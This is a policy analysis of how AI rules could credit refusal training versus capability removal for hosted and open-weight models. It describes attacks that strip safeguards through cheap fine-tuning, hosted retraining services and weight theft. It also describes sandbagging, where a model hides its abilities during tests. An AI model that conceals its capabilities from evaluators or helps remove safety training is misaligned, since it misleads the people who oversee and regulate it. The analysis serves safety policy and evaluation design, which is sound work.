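Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), GovAI researchers writing in their own names, proposed that developers define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and release a model only if it lacked those capabilities or had adequate mitigations. The rule wouldn't give either method more credit, since capability removal could meet the first condition and refusal training could help to meet the second. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would also write a safety case and explain what would invalidate it.

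The best reason for neutrality is that techniques change faster than rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes training a model to hold false beliefs about a hazardous procedure, so that its instructions don't work. The method doesn't yet generalise reliably. Because such a model neither refuses nor simply lacks knowledge of the subject, regulators applying a rule that ranked removal above refusal would have to decide how to classify it. Under a neutral rule, they could ignore the classification and look at the test results.

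Removal also takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model. In a joint submission on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and Data & Society (2024) cited evidence that automated data filters disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people. They also suggested that public health experts could help developers weigh preventing weapons misuse against freedom of information and public education. Hacking raises a similar problem, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A provider that hosts its model can switch off refusals for a vetted hospital or security team, but it can't give them knowledge the model never learned unless it has trained another version that has it. The EU Code leaves room for this argument, since recital (f) favours methods that preserve useful abilities and Measure 5.1 doesn't rank its examples.

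A neutral rule needs good measurements. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit backed by AI companies, recommended evaluating both the underlying model and the system with its safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed that developers track which misuse they detect, which they miss and why some mitigations fail, and then adjust their methods. In these submissions, neither organization asked NIST to favor removal or refusal.

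Judging safeguards by test results is difficult because the results depend on the test conditions. CDT and Data & Society wanted red teams to know the common jailbreaks and to work with the same filters and tools as real users. Real users of an open-weight model can retrain it, so a realistic test would include retraining, and refusals would then do badly. Schuett and colleagues accept that release matters, and wanted developers of open models to consider alternatives to publication, assess risks more extensively, and not publish a model more capable than all existing ones. Rules can therefore be neutral between refusal and removal and still treat open-weight models strictly.

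### Letting the form of release decide

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for different treatment in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. They would let the provider of a hosted model count refusals and monitoring when assessing what the model can do. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training.

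Tse and colleagues start by considering who can use a published model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can do modest retraining, and professional teams can alter the whole model. Some actors have as much money and computing power as the developer, and any capable team can share an altered copy with everyone else. Tse and colleagues would allow full publication only if the risk were broadly acceptable for both the released model and maliciously retrained copies.

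Refusals contribute very little under this standard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, with less than $200 of computing. Another team removed a model's safeguards with roughly 100 examples. Data filtering does better, and Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available. But someone can still teach a model a capability it never learned, and Glarou and Jaggi found that this took little text in their experiments. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that nobody can reactivate such a capability.

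Z.ai's participation makes the proposal more credible because the proposal would burden the company itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

The proposal is lenient towards hosted models because a provider could count refusals twice, which the EU Code largely prevents. Its reliance on monitoring also threatens privacy, since people type sensitive things into chatbots. In its comments on the second draft, CDT argued that the search for misuse doesn't justify indiscriminate access to users' conversations. It recommended techniques that show developers only anonymised, aggregated prompts. These protect privacy, but they probably make it harder to catch one careful misuser.

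The third problem is that hosted and open aren't the only options. Researchers have removed a hosted model's refusals using the retraining service its provider offered to customers. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the provider keeps the rest, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A regulator could handle these cases by testing what people can do with the access they receive, without first deciding whether the model counts as open.

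Tse and colleagues also suggest lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. This is sensible if the developer measures the model only as released. If the developer has already measured it after tampering, a lower threshold partly counts the same danger twice, because the tampering test already covers the loss of refusals. Model F, at 44% after retraining, would fail at an open-weight threshold of 40%, just as it did with a ten-point margin under the EU Code. Some reduction is still reasonable, because attackers will improve and the developer can't recall the weights.

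In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reach a similar conclusion by placing the burden of proof on developers. They argue that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively. They also point out that, without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

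### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, objected to the first draft for the opposite reason. Its members thought NIST was asking open-weight developers for things they can't do, such as withdrawing access or monitoring use. They wanted NIST to judge models by marginal risk and to leave some duties to the businesses that build products from a model.

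In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) made the same complaint on behalf of a technology policy think tank, calling parts of the draft "flatly hostile to open-source models". He contrasted it with a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the same department, which found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. Jung wanted separate guidance for open and closed models, while the AI Alliance wanted guidance that didn't single out either. Both wanted to prevent open models from being treated more strictly than closed models with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

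This argument is strongest against capability removal, since a filter that misusers can avoid by choosing another model still deprives medical researchers of useful knowledge. Biology tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b give the argument some support. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

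Marginal risk has wide support as a principle. The Frontier Model Forum considers it appropriate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged this way. Most of the disagreement is about the baseline.

A baseline that moves with each release allows risk to build up. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40% on the hazardous biology test and a rule ignores increases of up to three points. Four releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the best score to 52%, past the developer's 50% line, and none of them would count as risky. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses for biology, would prevent the build-up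 but would also hold a developer responsible for risks that other companies had already created.

The baseline also depends on how much credit hosted models get for their refusals. Suppose Model R is available only as a hosted model, and another developer wants to publish a model that scores 60%. If the baseline is the 70% that Model R can reach without its refusals, publication seems to add nothing. If the baseline is what a misuser can get from Model R despite its refusals and filters, publication may add a lot. The more a regulator trusts refusals on hosted models, the more marginal risk it will attribute to open release. An open-weight developer can't treat a hosted model's full capabilities as already available unless it also argues that the hosted model's safeguards don't work.

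The evidence has also changed since the NTIA's report. In 2026 the US and UK institutes found that open-weight models could carry out substantial parts of a cyberattack. OpenAI's researchers warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's High threshold. These findings don't show that open models have caused a catastrophe, but the institutes' results are the kind of evidence the NTIA wanted the government to collect. Waiting for harm is a poor policy because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

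Tse and colleagues propose a compromise in which the scrutiny a model needs depends on how it compares with the best hosted models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified checks. This spares most small developers the heavier requirements, but if the best hosted models become very dangerous, a model well behind them could still be dangerous enough to need a full test.

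Governments could also encourage safer open models without restricting the others. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing safer open models a national priority, because most of the capable open models are now Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. If developers had to pass tampering tests to qualify, the safe harbour would reward removal without adding duties for those who didn't want the protection.

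### Whether a regulator can confirm that a capability is gone

No test can prove that a capability is absent, and even a tampering test shows only that one set of attacks failed. Evaluators must choose the training text, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment, and poor choices can make a weak defence look strong. Casper and colleagues add that most research has focused on fine-tuning, although attackers can also merge a model with another one or delete some of its weights.

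Schuett and colleagues note that a model might do well on an ordinary benchmark of hazardous knowledge because it has memorised the questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, argued more generally that relying on evaluations could create a false sense of security. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also recommended testing whether safeguards are adequate.

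A regulator could also look at how the developer trained the model. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training", in which developers use cryptographic records to show that a model went through a particular training process. Such records could help confirm that the developer used its filtered data, which would be hard to tell from the finished model, but they couldn't show what the model had worked out from the remaining text. Filters also vary in quality. Casper and colleagues read OpenAI's results for gpt-oss as evidence that its filter was ineffective, though this is hard to confirm without an unfiltered version for comparison. Proof that a developer filtered its data therefore shouldn't earn credit by itself.

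Under a method-neutral rule, someone still has to decide which attacks count. A release-based rule at least supplies a principle, that evaluators should try whatever attacks the release makes possible. A regulator can assess marginal risk more easily in one respect, because it can give two models the same amount of retraining and compare them without having to establish that either one lacks the capability. The result still depends on a sensible baseline and an attack that works well on both models.

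### What happens if someone steals the weights

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, they have what amounts to an open-weight copy, and most of the justification for crediting the model's refusals is gone. In a footnote to its first draft, quoted by Jung, NIST acknowledges that limiting access to weights works only if the developer can prevent theft. A release-based rule that judges hosted models as deployed therefore needs a security requirement, and it should give refusals less credit if security is weak.

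This doesn't mean hosted models should face the full open-weight test. Publication gives everyone the weights, while theft may never happen, and a thief may keep the copy private. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year and a stolen copy would do as much harm as publication. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is about 14%, so the expected harm is about a seventh of the harm from publishing. A developer might accept that risk for a moderately dangerous model but not for one that could help cause a pandemic.

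Removal is a useful second defence if a model is stolen, although its value depends on who steals it. A criminal group might lack the data or expertise to restore the removed virology knowledge, but a government that can steal a well-guarded model can probably also afford to retrain it.

The AI Alliance argued that the risk of theft is minimal or nonexistent for an open model, and asked NIST to limit its advice on confidentiality to proprietary models. The request is reasonable for security guidance, but the argument doesn't help justify publishing a model. If theft of a model's weights would be dangerous, publishing them would be dangerous too. An open-weight developer's best reply is that an equally capable model is already available, but then theft of a comparable hosted model would also add little risk.

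### Low scores and the incentive to hide a capability

A rule that rewards low scores on ordinary tests can encourage developers to hide a capability instead of removing it, because hiding it usually takes fewer resources. The following hypothetical comparison adds Model U, which had the same knowledge as Model R until its developer applied unlearning. The scores after retraining follow the pattern in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtering and in the Gauss-Newton unlearning experiments.

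| | Model F (filtered data) | Model U (unlearning) |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must act | Before pretraining | After pretraining |
| Score on the ordinary test | 30% | 30% |
| Score after 200 steps of retraining | 32% | 68% |

If a regulator credits the ordinary score, both developers stay below the 50% line, and the developer of Model F gains nothing from having planned ahead and may choose unlearning next time. This can happen without anyone lying, because a developer that gets the score it wants has little reason to keep testing. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests creates an incentive to game evaluations with "superficial safeguards".

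Training can hide a model's abilities by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. Shallow unlearning can cause this, and so can training meant to stop a model from refusing. If that training targets only explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. This is a problem for the EU Code's approach, because a helpful-only version made this way could score below its real ability. Evaluators should therefore also check whether a little training on the subject produces a sudden improvement.

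Each approach to credit needs its own protection against developers hiding a capability instead of removing it. A method-neutral rule should base credit on the model's score after retraining, and require the developer to give evaluators the version from before unlearning. A release-based rule already bases credit on the score after retraining for open weights. It should do the same for hosted models, at least when the developer claims that a capability is missing. Otherwise, a provider could present unlearning as removal and rely on customers being unable to test the claim.

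When rules assess marginal risk, a developer that hides a capability can claim that its model adds little to what is already available. If someone later recovers the capability from the published weights, the baseline rises, and other developers can cite the first model to justify releasing theirs. A regulator could reduce the reward for hiding capabilities by requiring tampering tests before release and by barring developers from counting their own earlier models in the baseline.
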